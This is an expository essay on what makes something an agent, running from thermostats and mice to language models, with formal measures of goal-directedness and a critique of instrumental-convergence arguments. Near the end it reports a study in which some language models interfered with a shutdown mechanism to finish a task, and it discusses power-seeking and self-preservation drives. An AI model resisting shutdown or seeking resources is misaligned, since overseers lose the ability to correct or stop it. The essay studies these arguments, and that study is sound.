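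Almost any system can be described as having a goal. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 °C perfectly fits the goal "output 20", and a rock fits the goal of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock. We need some principle to separate such goals from meaningful ones, and Abel and colleagues argue that the choice of principle is arbitrary.

A thermostat does one thing at 18 °C and another at 22 °C, but the rule it follows stays the same. It therefore adapts if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if the rule itself has to change. The same is true of a Go network once its training is over. This may show only that "adapt" has two meanings. People can disagree about whether a man of 180 cm is tall, but that doesn't make his height a matter of perspective.

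Abel and colleagues describe their argument as "purely philosophical" and leave a mathematical definition of reference frames and a proof of their main claim to later work. They show that each judgment requires a choice, but this does not show that the choice is arbitrary, because some choices may be better than others.

### A partial formal version

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same team, is a step toward a formal version. It defines an agent relative to an *interface*, which is a set of possible actions and a set of possible observations. An agent turns the history so far into probabilities for its next action, and an environment turns it into probabilities for the next observation. If we swap the two sets, every agent becomes an environment and vice versa. A room is then an agent that observes heater settings and acts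 by producing temperatures.

One speculative proposal defines agency using two quantities, both measured in bits. *Plasticity* is how much a system's observations influence its actions, and *empowerment* is how much its actions influence its later observations. Under this proposal, a system is an agent if and only if both are above zero. This excludes a stuck thermostat and a heater's timer, because nothing that either could observe changes what it does.

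"Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment" proves that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that the agent's empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. So whenever a thermostat meets the paper's condition for agency, the room it heats does too.

How we judge a working thermostat also depends on whether we measure only what it does or everything that a controller in its place could do. The definition allows both. Its empowerment is zero on the first measure, because its past readings completely determine its next action and learning that action gives us no new information about the next reading, but above zero on the second. The mathematics makes the choices explicit, but it doesn't define a reference frame or include the promised proof.

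*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) also treats agents as relative, here to a chosen layer of description. Within that layer, though, it is a causal question whether intervening on the agent's interface changes what happens outside.

### Every behavior fits some goal

The claim about goals has the most mathematical support. If a utility function scores every outcome zero, every action is as good as any other, so whatever a system does is the best it could do. This function therefore fits a stone, a thermostat and a person equally well.

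In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove that we can ascribe to any system a goal and a belief about what kind of world it is in, such that its behavior would serve that goal in that world at least as well as any other. If the system's behavior is deterministic, we can even choose the goal and belief so that no other behavior would be as good. For example, we can say the heater's timer believes that if it once departs from its schedule, it can never succeed.

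More observation wouldn't help, because McGregor and colleagues assume the observer already knows how the system would respond to every possible series of inputs. They call their result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for recognizing agents by some special kind of behavior. They also concede that such a strange belief would rarely explain anything, and that their framework doesn't yet provide a way to tell which interpretations are better.

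Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) show in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that an observer can interpret any system that succeeds at a regulation task as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. The observer imposes these beliefs on the system, and they may be trivial.

### Why simplicity is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that choosing the simplest goal that fits a system's behavior is not enough to identify its goal. They explain behavior with a goal and a *planner*, which turns the goal into actions and includes any biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions and has to guess both.

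Take a thermostat in a cold room. At least three accounts predict that it will turn the heater on:

| Score for heating | Score for not heating | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | Picks the action with the highest score |
| −1 | 1 | Picks the action with the lowest score |
| 0 | 0 | Heats a cold room whatever the scores are |

On the account with reversed scores, the thermostat dislikes a comfortable room but always produces one because it chooses the action with the lowest score. Changing "highest" to "lowest" and reversing the signs hardly makes the description longer, so we can't use simplicity to decide whether the thermostat wants warmth or wants to avoid it. The account with zeros is the thermostat's rule with an empty goal attached, and it is among the simplest of all.

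The problem is worse for people, because a sensible account of what they want has to identify their mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of how much they really value chocolate has to include the size of that effect, while an account that assumes people always do exactly what they want can leave it out.

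Armstrong and Mindermann prove that degenerate accounts are among the simplest, and that reversing an account leaves it about as simple. Their arguments that a sensible account is more complex are only informal. The proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language for measuring simplicity, because someone could invent a language in which the sensible account is the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that we can't get these from observation alone. People often agree about one another's goals, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

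Most of this concerns *which* goal a system has. The thermostat has a goal whether it loves or hates warmth. But the account with zeros describes it as a device without a goal, and simplicity can't rule out that account either. Orseau and colleagues had the same difficulty when they weighted descriptions by length.

There may still be a fact about the goal, just as the same evidence may fit two suspects when only one is guilty. We could open the thermostat and find the stored set point, but Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside is enough in general. Researchers who look for goals inside a neural network train a detector on examples they already regard as goal-directed, so they have decided in advance what counts as having a goal. It is also unclear how specific a goal is. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that measures of goal-directedness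 show only how well a formal model fits a system.

### Bets, trains and thermometers

We can choose how to describe something, but some descriptions are still better than others. Dennett (1991) argues this in *Real Patterns* using a picture of 900 black and white dots. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form black bars with a few errors, we can use far fewer bits by sending "ten black, then ten white, and so on" and listing the exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if no one has thought of that description.

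Two people can find different patterns in the same data. In Dennett's example, Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and makes fewer. Both get rich by betting on what comes next, whereas nobody has got rich by betting on the patterns astrologers see.

On this view, "output 20" is a poor goal to ascribe to the broken thermostat because it predicts nothing that "stuck at 20" doesn't. A good description must be usable as well as short. Dennett imagines a chess-playing computer built within a huge grid of cells that each switch on or off according to one simple rule. Anyone could predict its next move exactly by applying the rule to trillions of cells, but it is much easier to ask which move is best.

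Dennett still leaves the observer some choice of description. Two observers might have different accounts of what a person believes and wants, and disagree about whether she will order steak or lobster. If each is right about equally often over the years, Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which account is true.

The term "reference frame" suggests a comparison with velocity. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h in a train going 100 km/h moves at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the track. Both figures are objectively correct. Agency could likewise be relative to a frame and still be objective once we fix the frame.

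But anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one velocity into the other, and nobody has a similar rule for agency. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared different accounts of a person to temperature scales, since a temperature is equally real in Fahrenheit and Celsius. Dennett objects that two accounts of a person can lead to different predictions, while changing the temperature scale never changes a prediction. The same objection applies to the comparison with velocity, which therefore shows that relative facts can be objective, but not that facts about agency are objective in the same way.

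Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* that frame-dependence makes agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself", so it can't be an objective feature of anything. The comparison with velocity answers part of this objection, since velocity is also relative to a frame and is still considered real. Their case is stronger against Abel and colleagues' claim that the frame is *arbitrary*, because if any frame will do, we learn nothing about a thing from being told that it is an agent in one of them.

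Kagan and colleagues' own classes of systems don't fully avoid the problem. They put "classical on/off thermostats" among systems without memory and "Bang Bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, among systems with memory. But whether a thermostat with two limits has a memory depends on where we draw its boundary. If the heater is inside, the heater's state serves as the memory. If the heater is outside and the control unit can sense its state, the unit needs no memory.

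López-Díaz and Gershenson worry that if an agent is anything to which an observer can ascribe a preferred state, the concept no longer separates a system's own norms from purposes a user imposes on it. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) also objects that whether a system counts as an agent may vary with the observer, and looks instead for laws specific to the agent. But those laws hold at a coarse-grained level, so defenders of this approach need to show that the level doesn't depend on someone's choice.

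### Testing one description against another

If agency is in the system, one description should keep predicting better than its rivals as we interfere with the system in new ways. We can try this with three goals for the thermostat:

| Change | What happens | "Heater on half the time" | "Room near 20 °C" | "Reading near 20 °C" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, 5 °C outside | Heater on half the time | Right | Right | Right |
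| −5 °C outside | Heater on five-sixths of the time | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Lamp warms the sensor by 3 °C | Room near 17 °C | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Heater replaced by a cooler | Cooler stays on in a cold room | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Before anyone interferes, all three goals fit the thermostat's behavior equally well. The cold front and the lamp rule out two of them, so the choice between goals is not arbitrary. The remaining goal fails to predict what the thermostat does with the cooler, while the thermostat's three-line rule is right every time. Adding that the thermostat believes the cooler is a heater and never learns otherwise would make the goal fit again, but that description is longer than the rule and predicts no better.

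The evidence would favor frame-dependence if one description treated something as an agent, another did not, and both kept predicting its behavior about equally well however we interfered with it. It would also favor frame-dependence if adding information from either description to the other did not improve its predictions, as with Brown and Jones.

Which description predicts better depends on the question. The thermostat's rule better predicts when the heater will switch, while its goal predicts the room's temperature more quickly. Abel and colleagues could say that choosing between these questions is choosing a frame, which would be reasonable for a thermostat because both descriptions are short and useful. But it is much harder to find a question about a falling stone that a goal helps to answer, or to predict where someone will spend the weekend without mentioning what they want.

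## Whether one scale runs from thermostat to person

Even people who accept that a thermostat is an agent usually think that a person is much more of one. The difference could be one of degree, or there could be a threshold that a system has to cross, as water does when it freezes. Franklin and Graesser assumed a difference of degree when they put the thermostat at the low end of their class of agents and humans at the high end. If they were right, we should be able to say what people have more of than thermostats do.

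### Several things to have more of

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes AI agents along four dimensions. *Autonomy* is the ability to act without outside direction, *efficacy* is the ability to affect the environment, *goal complexity* is how complicated a goal the agent can pursue, and *generality* is how wide a range of tasks it can handle. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel designed the scheme to help regulators avoid applying identical rules to very different systems, but we can also try it on simpler things.

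The autonomy levels run from 0 to 5 and come from a scale for self-driving cars. A level 1 system automates a single task, and a level 5 system does everything without oversight. A thermostat could be level 1 because it automates a single task, or level 5 because that task is its whole job and nobody oversees it.

Efficacy depends on how much an agent can change and on where it acts. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish simulated environments, physical ones, and "mediated" ones, in which people carry out what the system suggests. A system with a small effect on the physical world scores 3 out of 5, the same as one with almost complete control of a simulation. The thermostat therefore scores at least as high as the Go network, which shares control of its board with an opponent. A language model that buys a train ticket doesn't fit any of the three environments well, since it needs no person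 to act for it and handles no physical objects.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale of goal complexity runs from no goal, through a single goal pursued directly, to the ability to generate new goals without limit. A thermostat is one step above the bottom and a person is at the top. They say that an entity with no goal is not an agent, so even their graded scheme has a cutoff between having no goal and having one.

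The biologist Michael Levin compares systems by the size of the goals they can pursue in space and time. He calls the outer limit of those goals a system's *cognitive light cone*. A bacterium responds to the sugar around it over a few seconds, while a person can plant a forest that will mature after their death. The comparison can include cells, animals and machines, but space and time can give different rankings. A power grid controller may steady the current across a whole country but only from one second to the next, while a squirrel stores nuts in one small wood for the winter.

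The table below compares the six test systems and a company on five dimensions drawn from these proposals. Foresight could be divided further, for example by Rosenblueth and colleagues' orders of prediction.

| System | Range of goals | Foresight | Flexibility | Scale of effects | Works without supervision for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling stone | None | None | None | A dent in the ground | Does not apply |
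| Thermostat | One | None | None if its heater starts to cool | One building | Years |
| Bacterium | A few | Almost none | Slight | Its immediate surroundings | Its whole life |
| Go network, training over | One | In effect, to the end of the game | None if the rules change | One board | One game |
| Language model in a loop with tools | Whatever users ask for | To the end of the task | Some, within a session | Whatever its tools reach | One task |
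| Person | Very many, including new ones | Decades | High | Usually a family, a workplace or a town | Most of adult life |
| Company | Many, mostly tied to its business | Decades | High but slow | Up to millions of people | Never entirely, because of owners and regulators |

One system clearly ranks above another if it is at least as high in every column and higher in at least one. A person clearly ranks above a thermostat. But neither a person nor a company clearly ranks above the other, because a company usually affects more people, while a person can have goals, such as learning the cello, that no company has. The same is true of a bacterium and a language model, because the bacterium needs no instructions, but the model can pursue far more goals once it has been given some.

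We could rank systems in a single order by scoring each one on several properties and adding up the scores, but the order would depend on how much each property counts. Suppose a thermostat scores 5 for independence and 1 for range of goals, and a language model scores 2 and 5. With equal weights, the language model ranks higher, by 7 to 6. If independence counts double, the thermostat ranks higher, by 11 to 9.

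Other dimensions can put systems in a single order. Miehling and colleagues grade five systems on how they generate actions, how well they represent the results of those actions, and how they adapt. The grades never conflict, and they give this order from lowest to highest: thermostat, language model, self-driving car, robotic gripper, human. The gripper ranks above the language model because it models the effects of its own movements and updates its policy after failures. But the grades leave out the range of goals, on which the language model would easily rank above the gripper. Miehling and colleagues call agency a spectrum but exclude the thermostat from it because it can't adapt.

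### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

A single scale is more plausible for a single quality, such as goal-directedness. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of it called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), which builds on Dennett's intentional stance. MEG measures how much better we can predict a system's behavior by ascribing a goal to it than by guessing at random.

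To calculate it, we need to know what a system with a given goal would do. Real systems make mistakes, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success that is possible. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it (the one with maximum entropy), which avoids assuming anything else about the system. If the system makes one decision $d$ in a situation $s$, and $U$ is its utility function, these policies all have the form

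$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d,\,s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d',\,s]}}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]$ is the utility that the system can expect from choosing $d$. The number $\beta$ says how reliably it picks the better option. At zero it chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it makes fewer and fewer mistakes. The score of a policy $\pi$ that chooses among $k$ options is then

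$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{k}\right]$$

For a system that makes several decisions, the differences are added up, and the expected utility takes later decisions into account.

Suppose that a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes toward it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best prediction is that the mouse will go toward the cheese with probability 0.8, which corresponds to $\beta = \ln 2$. The average logarithm of the probability that this prediction gives to the mouse's choices is

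$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 \approx -0.50$$

Random guessing gives $\ln \tfrac{1}{2} \approx -0.69$, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that chooses at random scores zero.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change the score. They also prove that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect, as a thermostat would for the room's temperature if someone cut the wire to its heater. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its choices are just as easy to predict from the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds this odd could give such a mouse a negative score.

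They tested the measure on a simulated grid with a goal in one corner, a cliff along the top and a wind that sometimes blew the agent toward the cliff. The score fell toward zero as they made the agent's moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the goal area, because success became easier and so was weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for the goal.

But MEG doesn't rank thermostats below people. A thermostat that checks the room every ten minutes makes 144 on-or-off choices a day. If each is the only best choice for its goal, the thermostat's daily score is 144 × 0.69, or about 100. Dividing by the maximum possible score corrects for the number of choices, but the thermostat then gets a perfect 1, while the mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time gets 0.28. A person who sometimes makes mistakes would also score below the thermostat. MEG compares a goal's predictions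 only with random guessing, so the thermostat gets full credit even though a three-line rule predicts the heater just as well.

The score also depends on which goals we consider. Any system that never acts at random, even the heater's timer, gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues say it wouldn't be very informative to measure how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it writes.

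### Tests on language models

A system can fail because it lacks an ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, count only the second kind of failure as a lack of goal-directedness. Their score is

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of abilities} - \text{random result}}$$

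In one task, language models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, chosen from a simulated set of three, four or five blocks that were each between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading was off by about 10%, so it needed several readings to be sure. With five blocks, two random ones make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the best two make one of 17.5 cm. A model's score is its gain over the random average, divided by the gain it could achieve given how well it measures. A model that measures well enough to reach 17.4 cm but averages only 16.6 cm scores 1.6/2.4, or about 0.67.

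Everitt and colleagues tested each part of a task separately to find out what a model could do. They then simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it performed each part as well as it had in the separate tests. In one task, models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In another, they had to build those towers while the environment sometimes changed their actions and interrupted them with Wikipedia passages. A final task combined measuring, planning and building.

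The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models didn't fully use their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their remaining shortfall was small enough to be due to chance. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and then started building without measuring them again.

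Losing track in a long session wasn't the only cause, because the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the parts one by one in a single session than when they faced the whole task at once. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests the score measures something fairly stable about them.

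All eight models are now old. The study left out models that reason at length before acting because those models often made up the environment's replies. A low score may also mean that a model is pursuing a different goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times.

A thermostat would also get the top score on this scale, even on a night too cold for its heater, because it does everything it can. People who get bored or tired would often score lower.

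Studies from 2026 cover newer models but measure different things. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) examined 946 plans that models wrote while playing Risk, a board game about conquering territory. The final goal appeared in 58.5% of Gemini's plans, 3.1% of Claude's, 1.4% of Kimi's and 0.4% of GPT-5.1's, though a player can pursue a goal without writing it down. Models gained an average of 5.2 territories on turns when their plans mentioned the goal and 4.1 on other turns. But Gemini wrote most of the plans that mentioned the goal, and it mentioned the goal more often when it already held many territories, so mentioning it may have made no difference.

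Models also differ in how they choose goals for themselves. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that in one experiment GPT-5 repeated its previous goal 99% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 96%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 60%. A model can therefore be good at pursuing goals that users set and still explore very few of its own.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines both a model's behavior and its internals. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, find its way to a goal square on a grid. It made the best move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference. But when the researchers added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in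 17% of runs, perhaps because keys matter in so many games.

They then trained a second network to reconstruct, from the model's internal activity, the positions the model represented for itself and the goal. On average, about 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the reconstructed map. This suggests that many of its mistakes came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Some of these moves must fit the map by chance, since there are only four possible moves. Also, changing the activity at a single layer didn't reliably change what the model did.

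### Two proposed thresholds

Kagan and colleagues think that an agent must belong to the highest of three classes of information processing. A Class I system reacts to its input and has no memory. A Class II system has a memory but always follows the same rule. In a Class III system, the rule itself changes because of what the system has done. If $I_t$ is the input at time $t$, $R_t$ is the response and $\mathcal{T}_t$ is the current rule, then, leaving out random noise,

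$$R_t = \mathcal{T}_t[I_t], \qquad \mathcal{T}_{t+1} = \mathcal{G}(\mathcal{T}_t, R_t)$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ determines how the rule changes. Thermostats fall short of Class III. Kagan and colleagues consider Class III necessary for agency but not sufficient, which is just as well, because one of their own examples is an electrical component.

The example starts with a *memristor*, whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it has received in the past. It has a memory and a fixed rule, so it belongs to Class II. The paper then simulates a version with two extra quantities that slowly adjust how strongly it responds and around what level, and puts this version in Class III. But fixed equations govern the two new quantities, just as a fixed equation governs the memristor's resistance. If we count those quantities as memory, the new version is also in Class II. So the threshold between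 the two classes depends on what we call the rule and what we call memory. The same choice would decide the class of a language model whose weights stay fixed while its context grows.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* treats agency as a matter of degree above a minimum. To count as an agent, a system must have five elements, each at least to some degree: perception, intent, constraint, feedback, and a way of weighing what matters in the situation. A thermostat doesn't qualify because it does no weighing.

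However, each element only has to be present "at least in part", which is hard to apply to simple systems. A utility-based thermostat does weigh something. Either that counts and the threshold is very low, or we need to know how much weighing is enough, which is again a question of degree.

### A theorem about world models

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, offer a more precise candidate. They prove that an agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works. Their theorem says much more than the good regulator theorem, which a switch stuck at "off" can satisfy. It rests on these conditions:

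- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The chance that an action leads from one state to another doesn't change over time.
- The agent sees the whole state, has at least two possible actions, and doesn't choose at random.
- The agent accepts any goal made of up to $n$ steps, including a choice between alternatives. Its chance of success is always at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance.

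A *world model* here means an estimate of the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. The theorem says that someone who knows only how the agent responds to different goals can work out an estimate $\hat{P}$ with an error of at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof offers the agent bets. The mouse on the ice moves the way it chose 75% of the time. We ask it to make 100 attempts and bet on how many will work. It goes left first to bet on "at most 60" and right first to bet on "more than 60". A competent mouse goes right. If we change 60 to 90, it goes left. By trying other numbers, we find that it switches at about 75, so we can learn from its choices how slippery the ice is. A mouse that knew nothing about the ice couldn't reliably choose the better bet.

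Suppose that the true probability is one half and that the agent always achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate. The theorem then gives these limits:

| Steps in the longest goals | Largest possible error in the estimate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75, which tells us nothing |
| 11 | 0.24 |
| 101 | 0.07 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 |

The required accuracy increases gradually as goals get longer, except at the very bottom of the scale, where none is required. Richens and colleagues also prove that the choices of an agent concerned only with what happens immediately after its next action needn't reveal anything about these probabilities. A thermostat that reacts to the present reading doesn't need a world model, and the theorem gives no reason to think it has one.

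The theorem doesn't show that the agent uses its knowledge to plan. An agent that only looked up the right action for each goal in an enormous table would still contain a world model in this sense. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to people, since they never see the whole state of their environment and are very bad at achieving many goals.

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that sometimes choose at random. For the latter, $\delta$ must be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between two bets has at least half the best possible chance of winning, and we learn nothing from its choices. Cifuentes also shows that an agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the theorem originally required.

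### What evidence for a threshold would look like

The five thermostats in Russell and Norvig's scheme differ in which components they have, such as a model or a utility function. A device either has such a component or it doesn't, so designs can change in steps even if performance improves smoothly. For example, a thermostat with a poor model of the room may perform barely better than one with no model. Finding a component that people have and thermostats lack is therefore not enough to show that a threshold exists.

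A better test would be to train a series of agents on longer and longer goals and measure several abilities in each one. Researchers could check how accurate a world model its choices reveal, whether it adjusts when the effects of its actions change, and how well it handles new goals. If all these abilities improved sharply at the same point, that would be good evidence of a threshold. If they improved gradually, or at different points, any line between agents and other systems would be our choice.

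Richens and colleagues have done a small part of this. They trained agents with different amounts of experience in a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents with more experience could handle longer goals, and the average error in the world models recovered from them fell gradually, roughly as the theorem predicts, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. This favors a gradual scale, but only for one ability and one kind of agent in a tiny world. Nobody has yet shown whether adaptation and the ability to handle new goals would improve along with that ability.

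## What does not follow from calling a machine an agent

A thermostat and a person can both be agents in the broad sense and have little else in common. People easily forget this, because most of the agents they know are people. After calling a machine an agent, they may find it natural to blame the machine for what it does or to expect it to defend itself.

### Where the meaning shifts

Here is an argument of this kind in five steps:

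1. Anything that takes actions toward a goal is an agent.
2. A thermostat takes actions toward a goal, a room at 20 °C.
3. So a thermostat is an agent.
4. Agents try to stay in existence and gather resources, because both help with almost any goal.
5. So a thermostat will try to stop its owner from switching it off.

The argument makes a mistake philosophers call *equivocation*, because the meaning of "agent" shifts between steps 3 and 4. Up to step 3, an agent is anything that acts toward a goal. Step 4 is false in that broad sense, since a thermostat is a counterexample. It is plausible only for things that can work out what would help them reach their goals and then do it. Step 4 may be true if "agent" has this narrower meaning, but nobody has shown that a thermostat is that kind of agent.

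The argument is no better if we replace the thermostat with a language model in a loop. Its conclusion may be true of some models, but we have to study the models to find out.

Readers of the AI Alignment Forum's *Agent*, a reference page on a website about AI risk, could easily make the mistake of concluding that anything called an agent is potentially dangerous. The page first defines a rational agent as something that has a utility function, evaluates the consequences of its possible actions and takes the best one. It then gives Russell and Norvig's more general definition, in which an agent is anything that we can view as sensing and acting. After that, it warns that minds engaged in goal-directed behavior are potentially dangerous. The warning is about minds, so the page doesn't strictly make the mistake, but a reader who still had the second definition in mind would have to count thermostats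 as potentially dangerous.

The shift can also go the other way, from the narrow sense of "agent" to the broad one. If a language model has no needs or desires, it isn't an agent in the narrow sense, but it doesn't follow that it won't pursue a goal in ways its user would hate. It only has to be an agent in the broad sense to do that. Barandiaran and Almendros may be right that a language model has no goals of its own, but a model with access to a bank account could still empty the account.

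### Self-preservation as a means to an end

Omohundro made an early and influential case for something like step 4 in *The basic AI drives* (2008), arguing that advanced AI systems will tend to protect themselves, stop anyone from modifying their utility functions, and acquire resources. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), from his website Self-Aware Systems, adds that a system might spread out copies of itself so that losing any one would matter less.

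*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) developed this into the *instrumental convergence thesis*. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. According to the thesis, some instrumental goals help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. For example, an agent that wants only to calculate digits of pi may not care about surviving for its own sake, but it has a reason to survive because it will then calculate more digits. More computers would also help, so it has a reason to get them.

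Bostrom avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He points out that nobody would say people have a drive to fill out their tax returns, though doing so avoids trouble that would interfere with their other goals.

Bostrom limits the thesis to agents that are intelligent enough, since an agent has to recognize what would help it. The goal-based thermostat, which has to warm a room to 20 °C by 7:00 a.m., can't do this. Suppose it plans to start heating at 4:30 and its owner is about to switch it off at 4:00. Staying on would serve its goal, but the thermostat only compares times for starting the heater, using an equation about temperatures. The equation doesn't include its switch or its owner, so the thermostat can't work out that it should stay on, and it couldn't do anything about the switch even if it did.

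The argument that agents will seek more resources also holds only under certain conditions. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check the count repeatedly. Suppose the chance of a mistake is 1% and each check halves it. The first four checks reduce the chance by 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625 percentage points. If checking has no downside, the agent never has a reason to stop. If each check sets the agent back as much as a 0.1-point higher chance of failure would, it stops after three. Bostrom accepts that gathering more resources may not be worthwhile for agents without easy ways to acquire or use them.

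*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), an academic blog post from Responsible Intelligent Systems, objects to applying Omohundro's argument to existing kinds of AI, such as a chess computer that supposedly threatens anything that gets in the way of its winning. The Go network supports this objection because, although it might play better with more computing power, it chooses only among moves on the board, and none of those moves would get it more computing power.

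### Six features of a goal-directed system

The AI researcher Richard Ngo lists six features that make a system goal-directed in the way the argument needs. He treats each one as a matter of degree and doesn't consider the list precise or complete. A calculator probably has none of them. A satellite navigator has a little consequentialism, because it sends drivers around traffic jams.

| Feature | What it involves | Thermostat | Language model in a loop, 2026 |
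|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understanding that it is part of the world and affects it | No | Partly |
| Planning | Considering many courses of action, including long ones | No | Yes |
| Consequentialism | Choosing among plans by the value of their outcomes | No | Often |
| Scale | Responding to effects that are far away or far in the future | No | Usually only to the end of the task |
| Coherence | Working as a unit toward the plan it judges best | Only trivially, since it has one rule | Unevenly |
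| Flexibility | Changing its plans when circumstances change | No | Often |

A thermostat has none of the features that matter here, so it doesn't resist when someone switches it off.

Language models in a loop have most of these features to some degree. They can plan and carry out hundreds of steps, and can often tell when one of their own commands caused an error. They often adapted when Singh and colleagues blocked a known solution, which is good evidence of flexibility. The evidence for consequentialism and coherence is weaker, because one model collected useless keys on a grid and the Risk plans left out the final goal. Scale is probably the feature they have least of, since most of their goals end with the user's task.

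Even a short task can give a system a reason to stay on. Schlatter and colleagues reported in 2025 that some language models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. This fits Bostrom's account, in which unfinished work is enough to make a system avoid shutdown, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. The result doesn't show that the models would also resist after finishing, or that they thought about their own survival at all, since they may have treated the shutdown like any other obstacle.

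Even a system with all six features might not seek power, because that also depends on its goals. Ngo points out that a highly capable agent whose goal was to remain subordinate to people might never try to gain influence over them. A system can also become powerful without seeking power, if people hand it control of something important. So a machine with no interest in its own survival may still be unsafe.

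### Everything maximizes something

Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* examines a more mathematical argument that intelligent machines are dangerous. The argument starts from the idea that inconsistent preferences lead to losses. Suppose a homeowner prefers 19 °C to 20, 20 to 21, and 21 to 19, and will pay a penny for each change to a preferred setting. Starting at 21, the homeowner pays to move to 20, then to 19, then back to 21, and has lost three pennies for nothing.

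The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences aren't circular and meet a few other conditions chooses as if maximizing the average value of some utility function. A machine much more intelligent than people shouldn't make serious mistakes that people can spot, so it should look to us like a utility maximizer. Many people think utility maximizers are dangerous.

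Shah replies that *any* behavior maximizes some utility function. Let $h$ be everything that has happened so far and $a$ the system's next action:

$$U(h, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the system's policy takes action } a \text{ after } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A function can give a system one point at every step for doing what it does anyway, so that any other behavior scores lower. A thermostat that selects on or off 144 times a day could produce about $2 \times 10^{43}$ different sequences. For each sequence, there is a function of this kind that gives it 144 points and gives every other sequence fewer.

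We can't write this utility function down without already knowing the policy, so it doesn't help us predict anything. It also doesn't give the system a reason to protect itself. For example, a robot that only twitches until it breaks down maximizes a utility function that gives its highest score to twitching until exactly that moment and then stopping.

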